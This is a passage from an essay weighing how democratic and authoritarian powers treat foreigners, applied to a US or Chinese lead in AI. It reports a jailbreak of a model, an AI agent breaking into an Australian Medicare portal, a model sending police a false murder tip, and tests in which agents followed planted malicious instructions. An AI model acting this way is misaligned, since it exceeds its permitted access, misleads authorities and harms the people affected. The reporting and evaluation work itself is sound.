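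A democracy's voters could in theory punish leaders for such conduct, but only if they know about it and care. Secrecy gives leaders what O'Rourke calls plausible deniability, which lets them act against the values they proclaim. Even voters who know may not object. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, surveys show that people in intervening countries such as the United States have no problem with their own government's meddling abroad. If an American agency used an advanced model to break into a foreign election campaign's computers, American voters probably wouldn't know about it, or care if they did.

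Democracies seem to use sanctions more than autocracies do. Lektzian and Souva (2003), in *The economic peace between democracies*, argue that this is because democratic governments answer to a greater variety of interest groups. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025 that sanctions imposed without United Nations backing were associated with about 560,000 deaths a year. Governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already in crisis, so it is hard to tell how many of these deaths the sanctions caused, but even a small fraction would be a serious harm to people who had no say in the decision.

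### Democracies that ruled colonies

Colonial rule is the clearest test of how an elected government treats people it controls but doesn't answer to. Bueno de Mesquita has illustrated his theory with the case of King Leopold II of Belgium. At home, Leopold reigned under a constitution and an elected parliament, while Belgium extended the vote and regulated child labour. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only officials and soldiers who would deliver rubber. They took hostages, burned villages and mutilated people to get it. Millions may have died, though nobody kept a reliable count. Leopold ruled both countries, so his character can't explain the difference.

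Leopold's Congo was a private dictatorship, but the British cabinet had authority over Bengal during the famine of 1943. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what labourers could pay. The army had also confiscated boats and rice stocks near the coast so that invading Japanese forces could not use them. In the summer the viceroy asked London for 500,000 tons of grain, and ministers at first offered less than a third of that. Historians still argue about how many ships Britain could have spared during the war, but the same ministers kept Britain fed throughout the famine.

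Amartya Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine, that a free press and elections put pressure on governments to prevent it, only partly applies here. *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, embarrassed the authorities in August by printing photographs of the dying. Bengal also had an elected provincial government, but most adults couldn't vote for it, and it controlled neither shipping nor the currency. Only people in Britain could remove the ministers responsible.

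The shopkeeper in Nairobi may have grandparents who remember something similar. During the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, British authorities in Kenya hanged more than 1,000 people and held at least 80,000 in camps, where guards tortured many of them. In 2013, after British judges allowed elderly survivors to sue, the British government expressed regret and agreed to pay about £20 million to 5,228 Kenyans. An independent court eventually protected foreigners against a democratic state, but it took half a century.

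Voters can also end an empire once they lose too much by keeping it. In referendums, the French approved self-determination for Algeria in 1961 and independence in 1962, after a war in which their army had used torture widely. Portugal's dictatorship kept fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau until its own officers overthrew it in 1974.

### What authoritarian states did with their power

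Most of this looks mild compared with the worst authoritarian conquests. Nazi Germany murdered roughly six million Jews, more than 95 per cent of them from outside Germany, and killed more than three million Soviet prisoners of war or let them die. Imperial Japan killed millions of Chinese civilians. Both states wanted land for their own people, the motive that Downes links to the elimination of civilians.

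The Soviet Union shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940, annexed the Baltic states and deported many of their inhabitants. Its war in Afghanistan in the 1980s killed perhaps a million people and drove more than five million abroad. Levin's count, in which the United States interferes in more elections than the Soviet Union, understates Soviet interference because it covers only competitive elections. The Soviets and their local allies had ended competitive elections in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

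China's record is shorter. Mao Zedong's government took over Tibet in 1950–51 and was the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge, who killed between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians. China has not fought a full-scale war since its brief invasion of Vietnam in 1979, though a border clash with India killed at least 20 Indian soldiers in 2020, and Chinese ships regularly ram Philippine vessels or fire water cannon at them. China has also pressed other governments to send back Uyghurs and threatened the families of overseas critics. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes how autocrats now try to co-opt or silence institutions abroad as well.

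Comparing this with American conduct since 1979 does not by itself show that China is the more peaceful power, because for most of that time China had few bases abroad and a navy that seldom went far from home, while the United States could strike almost anywhere. A country without the means to overthrow distant governments will not have done so, whatever its intentions. The evidence is also uneven. Levin left China out of his data because its archives are closed, whereas congressional inquiries and declassified files exposed much of what the United States did. This difference in access partly explains why open societies look worse in counts of secret operations.

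One way to allow for the difference in power is to compare how each superpower treated countries within its own reach. After 1945 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid, while the Soviet Union took goods of roughly the same value out of Eastern Europe. The United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest, and about 2,500 Hungarians died.

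On that comparison the democracy was far better, but Western Europe isn't representative of the world. In 1954 the United States helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz. About 200,000 people died or disappeared in the country's later civil war, most of them at the hands of the army and its allies. Unlike a French person, a Guatemalan in 1980 would have had little reason to think American dominance gentler than Soviet dominance.

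American officials did many of these things out of fear of the Soviet Union, however, and might have behaved better without a rival. Thad Dunning (2004) found some support for this in sub-Saharan Africa. In the period he studied, 1975 to 1997, Western aid was associated with more democracy only after the Cold War ended. Until then, donors couldn't credibly threaten to drop a dictator who might turn to Moscow. A secure American lead in AI might likewise free the United States to ask more of its client governments. But O'Rourke notes that every administration since the Cold War has embraced regime change, so having no equal didn't stop the United States from interfering with other governments.

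### Covid-19 vaccines

At first, rich democracies mostly did not share Covid-19 vaccines with foreigners while their own citizens also wanted them. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's people. Canada had reserved several times what it needed. By early May 2021, China had exported about 250 million doses and the United States about 3 million, according to the data company Airfinity.

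India, also a democracy, exported around 66 million vaccine doses before a deadly wave of infections led its government to stop exports in the spring. Kenya received about a million of them in March and then waited months for another large delivery. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. A team at the University of Warwick later estimated that sharing vaccines according to need would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by then.

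Once Americans had enough vaccine, the United States donated nearly 700 million doses to other countries, more than any other country. China delivered more than 1.5 billion doses abroad, according to the consultancy Bridge, but sold most of them and donated about 330 million. American and European vaccines also worked better at first. In Hong Kong, two doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine gave people over 60 about 89 per cent protection against severe illness or death, compared with about 70 per cent for China's Sinovac. After a third dose there was little difference.

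China's early vaccine exports weren't necessarily more generous, because it had kept infections so low that its own people could wait. But for a nurse in Nairobi in spring 2021, a weaker vaccine was much better than none. The American and Chinese governments both acted from a mix of charity and rivalry, and sometimes put rivalry first. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against Sinovac's vaccine when they had few others. This went beyond putting Americans first, because it risked foreigners' lives to gain an advantage over a rival. The American public didn't learn of it until years later.

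### American health aid and the cuts of 2025

PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, is the strongest evidence that an elected government can do great good for people who will never vote for it. George W. Bush launched it in 2003, when few Africans with HIV could get treatment. It has since spent more than $100 billion, and the State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

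Independent research supports the view that PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, greatly reduced deaths. Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) used surveys covering more than 1.5 million adults in 27 African countries to compare changes in death rates in nine countries where PEPFAR had concentrated its work with changes in the 18 others. The odds that an adult would die fell by about 16 per cent more in the PEPFAR countries, or roughly 740,000 deaths prevented between 2004 and 2008. The two groups of countries could have differed in other ways, but within the PEPFAR countries deaths fell most where the programme was most active, as one would expect if it was responsible.

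Selectorate theory has trouble explaining PEPFAR as a way to buy policy concessions from recipient governments. The aid data that led Bueno de Mesquita and Smith to doubt humanitarian motives end in 2001, two years before PEPFAR began. Evangelical Christians campaigned for the programme, and both parties in Congress responded to voters' concern for foreigners by renewing it several times.

No authoritarian state runs a comparable programme today. In 2025 China promised the World Health Organization an extra $500 million over five years, which is about what PEPFAR had been spending every month. But autocracies have also saved foreign lives on a huge scale. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox, and over the next two decades it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Smallpox was killing up to two million people a year in the late 1960s and had disappeared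 by the end of the 1970s.

Foreigners who depend on voters' sympathy can also lose it quickly. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. The administration allowed HIV treatment to resume, but many clinics had already closed or dismissed staff. A study in *The Lancet* that July projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts lasted. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used the fall in spending and the cost of saving a life to estimate the likely number of deaths in 2025 alone at 500,000 to 1 million.

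These figures come from models, and the larger one depends on a disputed estimate of how many lives USAID had been saving. They would also be too high if other donors or local governments replaced some of the lost funding. Even so, a policy that may have killed hundreds of thousands of foreigners in a year did the government little political damage at home. Congress did protect some aid, refusing that summer to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR. People who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will judge the cuts less harshly than the Bengal or Guatemala cases, though the distinction may not matter much to a mother who can no longer get her medicine.

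### How much regime type matters to a foreigner

Democracies treat foreigners better than autocracies do on average, but the gap is much smaller and less dependable than the gap in how they treat their own citizens. It is widest in the most extreme cases, because the governments that set out to destroy whole foreign peoples in the last century were dictatorships. It is also clear for people in rich allied democracies. For people in poor countries that have something a great power wants, whether that power is a democracy has only weakly predicted how it treats them, and elected governments have sometimes installed their dictators.

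Even the better parts of this record justify racing only if the added danger is small enough. By the State Department's figure, PEPFAR has saved 25 million lives. Suppose that nothing like it would ever exist without a democratic superpower. If racing added a 0.36 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the expected deaths among the 7 billion people outside the United States and its allies would still equal the number of lives PEPFAR has saved.

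The worst authoritarian conduct changes this less than one might expect. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity, and the same share of those 7 billion people today would be 210 million. Suppose an authoritarian lead carried a one-in-ten chance of killing on that scale, a democratic lead carried none, and racing made an authoritarian lead 20 percentage points less likely, as in the worked example. Racing would then save about 4 million of the 7 billion in expectation, which would justify only about 0.06 percentage points of extra danger.

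Counting deaths leaves out the harm of living under a foreign dictatorship that never ends. Avoiding that harm is the strongest reason a Kenyan could have for accepting the dangers of the United States racing to lead in AI. She can't use the historical record to estimate how likely such a dictatorship is, because every empire so far has had rivals and has needed people to run it.

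## Whom AI rules and AI models favoured in 2025 and 2026

The United States led in AI throughout 2025 and 2026, so the decisions its government and companies made in those years are direct evidence of how a democratic lead affects foreigners. This evidence covers a short period, mostly under one administration, when the lead was only some months. But foreigners who hope for an American lead have to accept whichever president Americans elect.

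### Surveillance of Americans and of everyone else

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told AI companies that it would buy only from those that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic already had Claude running on the government's classified networks, but it refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which kept it out of military contracts.

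Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. AI could do the same with a Kenyan's records, but Amodei asked for no limit on that. He wrote that Anthropic supports the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

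OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead, and within days it added stronger wording on surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the new clause, which bars intentional use of the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. For surveillance of anyone else, the contract refers to existing law, which protects foreigners much less.

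The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general procedures every year, but no judge has to approve individual targets, of whom there were about 292,000 in 2024. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most other American spying abroad, and no court supervises it.

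Foreigners have some protection. In 2022 Joe Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. He also set up a review court for complaints from people in approved places, which include the European Union and Britain but not Kenya. The order still stands, but the law scholar Kristina Irion doubts that it offers much protection under the current administration.

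Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, argues that the companies never objected to mass surveillance as such. She writes that because American constitutional protection covers only domestic surveillance, the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target. She expects contract terms to do little to restrain the Pentagon and wants binding international rules instead. Until those exist, she thinks the European Union should demand that the United States treat Europeans' data as it treats Americans'.

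Defenders of the distinction reply that a state has far more power over its own citizens than over foreigners. The American government can arrest an American critic, tax her or take away her licence to work, but it can do little to a critic in Nairobi. Domestic surveillance can also be used against people who organise to vote a government out. If such surveillance destroyed American democracy, foreigners would lose whatever restraint that democracy had placed on American power.

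This reply supports stricter rules at home, but it doesn't justify having hardly any abroad. The United States has killed foreigners in drone strikes based on intercepted messages. It can also pass what it learns to governments that do have power over the people it watches. During the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed roughly half a million people, American embassy staff gave the army lists of communists' names. A Kenyan dissident whose government works closely with Washington could have reason to fear both.

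If DeepSeek refused to help the Chinese police watch Chinese citizens but offered its models for lawful spying on foreigners, an impartial judge would welcome the refusal, since it might protect 1.4 billion people. But it would not protect Americans, just as Anthropic's refusal does not protect Kenyans.

Other terms in these disputes do help foreigners. OpenAI's contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, America's main agency for intercepting foreign messages, unless they sign a new agreement. Both companies also refused to let their models run autonomous weapons, whose targets would mostly be foreigners. Amodei's stated reasons were that today's AI is too unreliable and that such weapons would put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

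In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. In a democracy that is Congress's job, but Congress is accountable only to Americans.

Anthropic also went to court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (2026,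 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

No Chinese company could sue its government over such a refusal with any hope of winning. Being able to do so is an advantage of democracy, and foreigners also benefit from it when an American company refuses something that would hurt them. But they can't rely on it, because the company chooses what to refuse.

### The ban on foreign users

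In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking abilities. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department order to cut off every foreign national from both models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

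The government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told senior officials about the trick, which was to ask Fable to read a program's code and point out the flaws. Criminals could use such flaws to break into computers, but defenders also look for them to fix them. Anthropic said the trick worked only in a narrow case and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. About 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban.

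Officials defended the export controls. One told Politico that they had spent hours begging Anthropic to work with them and that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, a White House spokesman said that the security concerns affected both the United States and its allies. If the danger was real, switching the models off benefited people everywhere.

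But the order itself applied only to foreigners. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while taking it away from a British hospital's security team. This may be partly because export law lets the Commerce Department control what foreigners receive, including foreigners inside the United States, but gives it no general power to stop Americans from using American software. Even so, export rules often treat allies more leniently than rivals, and this order did not.

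Britain asked for an exemption over the weekend. The Next Web, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. British hospitals, banks and government researchers had built Fable into their work and lost it without warning. The British minister for AI said the ban affected defence too, since the armed forces use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

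At the G7 summit a few days later, leaders of rich democracies raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the best American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* says that the allies were unsettled partly because the American restrictions were believed to be the first export control on particular AI models. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney thought nobody had done anything wrong so far, but that countries would be at fault if they kept relying on so few models.

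Americans got access back first. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

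The harm to outsiders was small. They lost two models for less than three weeks, Americans lost them too for most of that time, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. It matters more that a democratic government, facing what it considered an emergency, sorted people by nationality regardless of whether their country was a democracy, so its order treated a Canadian nurse and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. Anyone who expects a democratic lead to serve all democracies has to explain why the leading government would treat its allies better once its advantage was larger and they had fewer alternatives.

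Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the ban with the Snowden affair of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. After newspapers revealed how American intelligence collected foreigners' messages, Barack Obama reassured Americans that the programme didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed foreigners. His administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, partly because American companies were losing business. Foreigners can apply this pressure only while somebody else sells something nearly as good, so a very large American lead would weaken it.

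### British testers and the Australian breach

Foreigners also have an interest in knowing how dangerous a new model is. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing the most advanced American models before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of weaknesses. The institute has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

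According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic left the UK's safety testing institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. METR, an independent American group, did test the model, but the British government, which has to protect 70 million people, could not check Anthropic's judgement before the release.

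Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes an official who explained to Politico that "they're American companies". *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a *Telegraph* report that the administration had reversed itself by 11 October, and that American companies could again show new models to the British before release.

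Testing the models had given Britain some say over the dangers they create, while Kenya never had any. Britain lost that say for several weeks, even though it is a close ally with some of the best testers in the world.

Australians had a more concrete grievance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

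This is a mild example of how racing to develop AI endangers people who never agreed to it. An American company was developing a powerful system quickly and lost control of what the system did in Australia, though nobody in California seems to have meant any harm. Robert Goodin argues that a state that creates a danger owes more care to foreigners than to its own citizens. His point applies here because Australians had no vote on how American companies test their agents.

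The delay wasn't necessarily a sign of indifference to foreigners, since companies were slow to detect and report such incidents at home too. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the police complained that they didn't hear about the incident for about two months. In October Trump's AI task force told developers to report security incidents with their models. If those reports go only to Washington, foreign governments will still depend on American officials to pass on warnings. Australia is a rich ally whose prime minister can complain and be heard, but a poorer country might never discover that an agent had accessed its hospital records.

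### What Chinese practice offers foreigners

When Fable became unavailable in June, anyone could still download Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot can stop publishing new models, but neither it nor the Chinese government can withdraw copies already running on servers abroad. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially the open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Chinese practice therefore gave outsiders better access that month, whatever the motive, though copies held by criminals are just as hard to withdraw.

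Chinese models also carry their government's restrictions abroad. Since 2023, AI services for the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on a list of forbidden questions and make sure the models refuse at least 95 per cent. The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad, but a company that trains one model for both markets may export the censorship with it.

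For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the American models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. People in China lose most because they can't easily use other models, while a student in Kenya, for example, can ask an American one.

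Censorship may have side effects that users don't notice. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when requests contained no political words, and 27 per cent of the time when they said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of attempts. CrowdStrike suspected that the flaws were an unintended effect of training the model to respond negatively to certain subjects.

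Chinese rules on software flaws are more worrying for the rest of the world. Since September 2021, companies have had 48 hours to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Before a flaw becomes public, researchers may not share the details with foreigners other than the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry passes reports to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. State hackers may therefore learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

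Beijing has enforced these duties. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a flaw in free software that ran on millions of computers, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software. Users everywhere needed him to do this, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

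American agencies have hoarded flaws too. The National Security Agency secretly used one in Microsoft Windows for about five years. After the agency lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. Anthropic now lets American officials examine new models before release, and models that are good at finding flaws could give such agencies many more. American law still lets an American company tell a foreign hospital about a flaw at once, whereas Chinese law forbids a researcher to do so before the flaw is public, unless the hospital made the software.

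### Which countries language models favour

A country can also favour its own side through what its models tell people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked a range of American, Chinese and other models to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The two steps made it harder for a model to give a carefully neutral answer. Western models tended to rate defenders of liberal democracy more favourably than Chinese models did. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the same model gave more favourable ratings to figures whom Beijing approves of.

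A difference between two models doesn't show that either is biased. If an American model describes a jailed dissident more warmly than a Chinese model does, the American one may be more accurate. A country-swap test avoids this problem.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov et al., 2025) gave models a neutral account of a historical event with two countries' conflicting interpretations, and asked which was more accurate. The models favoured some countries' versions over others, and telling them to be unbiased reduced this only slightly. When the researchers swapped the country names attached to the two interpretations, some models chose according to the name rather than the content, while others detected that something was wrong.

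In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale asked four models from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to judge statements on 24 controversial subjects, changing only the supposed author. They collected 192,000 judgements. With no author named, the models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers attributed the same text to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with it less, and DeepSeek's agreement fell the most.

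DeepSeek's model rated Chinese speakers lower, which doesn't look like national loyalty. On subjects such as Taiwan, its output sometimes included the objection that a Chinese person wouldn't hold the view in question. The model was inferring the speaker's opinions from nationality, much as the Americans in Allan Dafoe's experiments guessed that a democracy would be rich and white. As a result, models from either country could treat a Chinese user who disagreed with her government unfairly.

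Bias in military advice could do more damage. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Alibaba's Qwen2 and models from Google and Meta were among the most aggressive. The models may have been reproducing a historical record in which the United States often intervenes, but that would not make their advice more welcome to people in a country where the United States might intervene.

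In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American models it tested. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. This weakness endangers users in any country, because an attacker could use it to make an agent steal a user's password.

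CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so its results deserve the same caution as Beijing's claims about American models would. Outsiders can easily repeat the security tests because the DeepSeek models are free to download. The test of political claims covered Chinese propaganda but not misleading claims by American officials, on which American models might have done worse. A Kenyan deciding which model to trust would need results on both.

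Later tests showed that the bias depended heavily on language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If that pattern holds for other Chinese models, their censorship affects foreigners less than people in China.

### How models weigh lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models value people in different countries equally. The team, led from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness or a different number in another. They then gave each outcome a score, or utility, that best explained the choices. For each country, they fitted a curve showing how the score rose with the number of lives, N:

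Utility = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is how strongly the model responds to the number of people, and b is how much it favours that country. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued Chinese lives above American ones, Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Nigerian lives most of all.

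An American company had built a model that put Americans last, which is disloyal but no more impartial than putting them first. The developers almost certainly didn't intend this. Their limited control over the model is a reason to doubt that AI built in a democracy will reflect that democracy's values.

The ratio of ten to one is less precise than it sounds. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is the exponential of the gap between their b values divided by a. With a gap of 2.3 and an a of 1, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives. If the model's preferences depended half as much on the number of lives, so that a was 0.5, the same gap would make the rate about a hundred to one. A model that hardly distinguishes ten lives from twenty can therefore appear to place an appallingly low value on the lives of people it ranks lower.

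The questions also forced the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison but let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, which it usually did. Most people would say the same, and would resent being told which nationality they preferred after refusing to pick one. The model may also have treated Nigerian patients as younger or less likely to get other treatment, in which case its answers would partly reflect estimates of need. The preference could still do harm, because an AI agent sharing out scarce medicine can't always decline to choose.

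*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, published in October 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, ran the same kind of test on newer models. Most still valued people's lives differently depending on their race, sex or immigration status. The exception was xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which valued them roughly equally. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 gave answers broadly similar to those of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Anthropic's models formed a separate group. On these results, a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose lives its model will favour, though it predicts fairly well whether the model will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

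## What people in third countries say

Adam Smith thought that neutral nations were the only impartial spectators of a quarrel between states. If he was right, people who belong to neither bloc should be better judges of the AI race than Americans or Chinese are. Pollsters have asked many of them about democracy, the United States and China, but rarely which country they want to lead in AI. Their preference can't be inferred from their other answers, because a Kenyan may want free elections at home, distrust Washington and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

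### Democracy at home

Most people say they want democracy. The research company Nira Data runs a yearly survey, the Democracy Perception Index, with a Danish foundation, the Alliance of Democracies. In 2026 it covered about 94,000 people in 98 countries, and more than two-thirds said having democracy in their country was very important, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey*. Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews people face to face, surveyed 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023. It found that 66 per cent of people preferred democracy to any other kind of government, but 53 per cent would accept the army taking over if elected leaders abused their power.

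These answers are about people's own governments and don't show which foreign power they would trust. In most countries, respondents to the Democracy Perception Index said that democracy's main purpose was to improve living standards. People who value democracy for that reason may also judge foreign AI by whether it improves their living standards, and could well choose a cheap Chinese model.

### Opinion of the two powers

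Foreigners' opinion of the United States has fallen fast. In the Democracy Perception Index, a country's net rating is the share of people who see it positively minus the share who see it negatively. Kyiv Post reports that the American rating dropped from +22 per cent in 2024 to −16 per cent in 2026, below Russia's −11 and China's +7. Respondents named the United States as the greatest threat to the world more often than any country except Russia and Israel (Cyprus Mail, *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds*, 2026). President Trump's wish to acquire Greenland, which belongs to an American ally, may have contributed. In 85 of the 98 countries surveyed, people sided with Greenland over the United States (Aris, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*, 2026).

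The polling company Gallup asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of the job performance of each great power's leadership. Between 2024 and 2025, median approval of American leadership fell from 39 to 31 per cent, while approval of China's rose from 32 to 36.

The Pew Research Center, another American pollster, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries in early 2026. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) tracks 20 of these countries over time. Across those 20, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2026, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

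Across the 36 countries, a median of 39 per cent said the American government respected its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26 per cent for the Chinese government. But in the 17 middle-income countries, 69 per cent called China a reliable partner and only 49 per cent said the same of the United States. Three-quarters said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 per cent for China. Many people evidently don't expect a government that treats its own citizens better to treat foreigners better too.

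Several of the countries that prefer the United States are near China. In Japan, 50 per cent of people have a favourable view of the United States and 11 per cent have a favourable view of China. In India the figures are 45 and 23 per cent. The Philippines and South Korea also prefer the United States, while America's neighbours, Canada and Mexico, prefer China. In 2023, 57 per cent of Canadians liked the United States and 14 per cent liked China. By 2026, after Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it an American state, the figures were 33 and 44 per cent.

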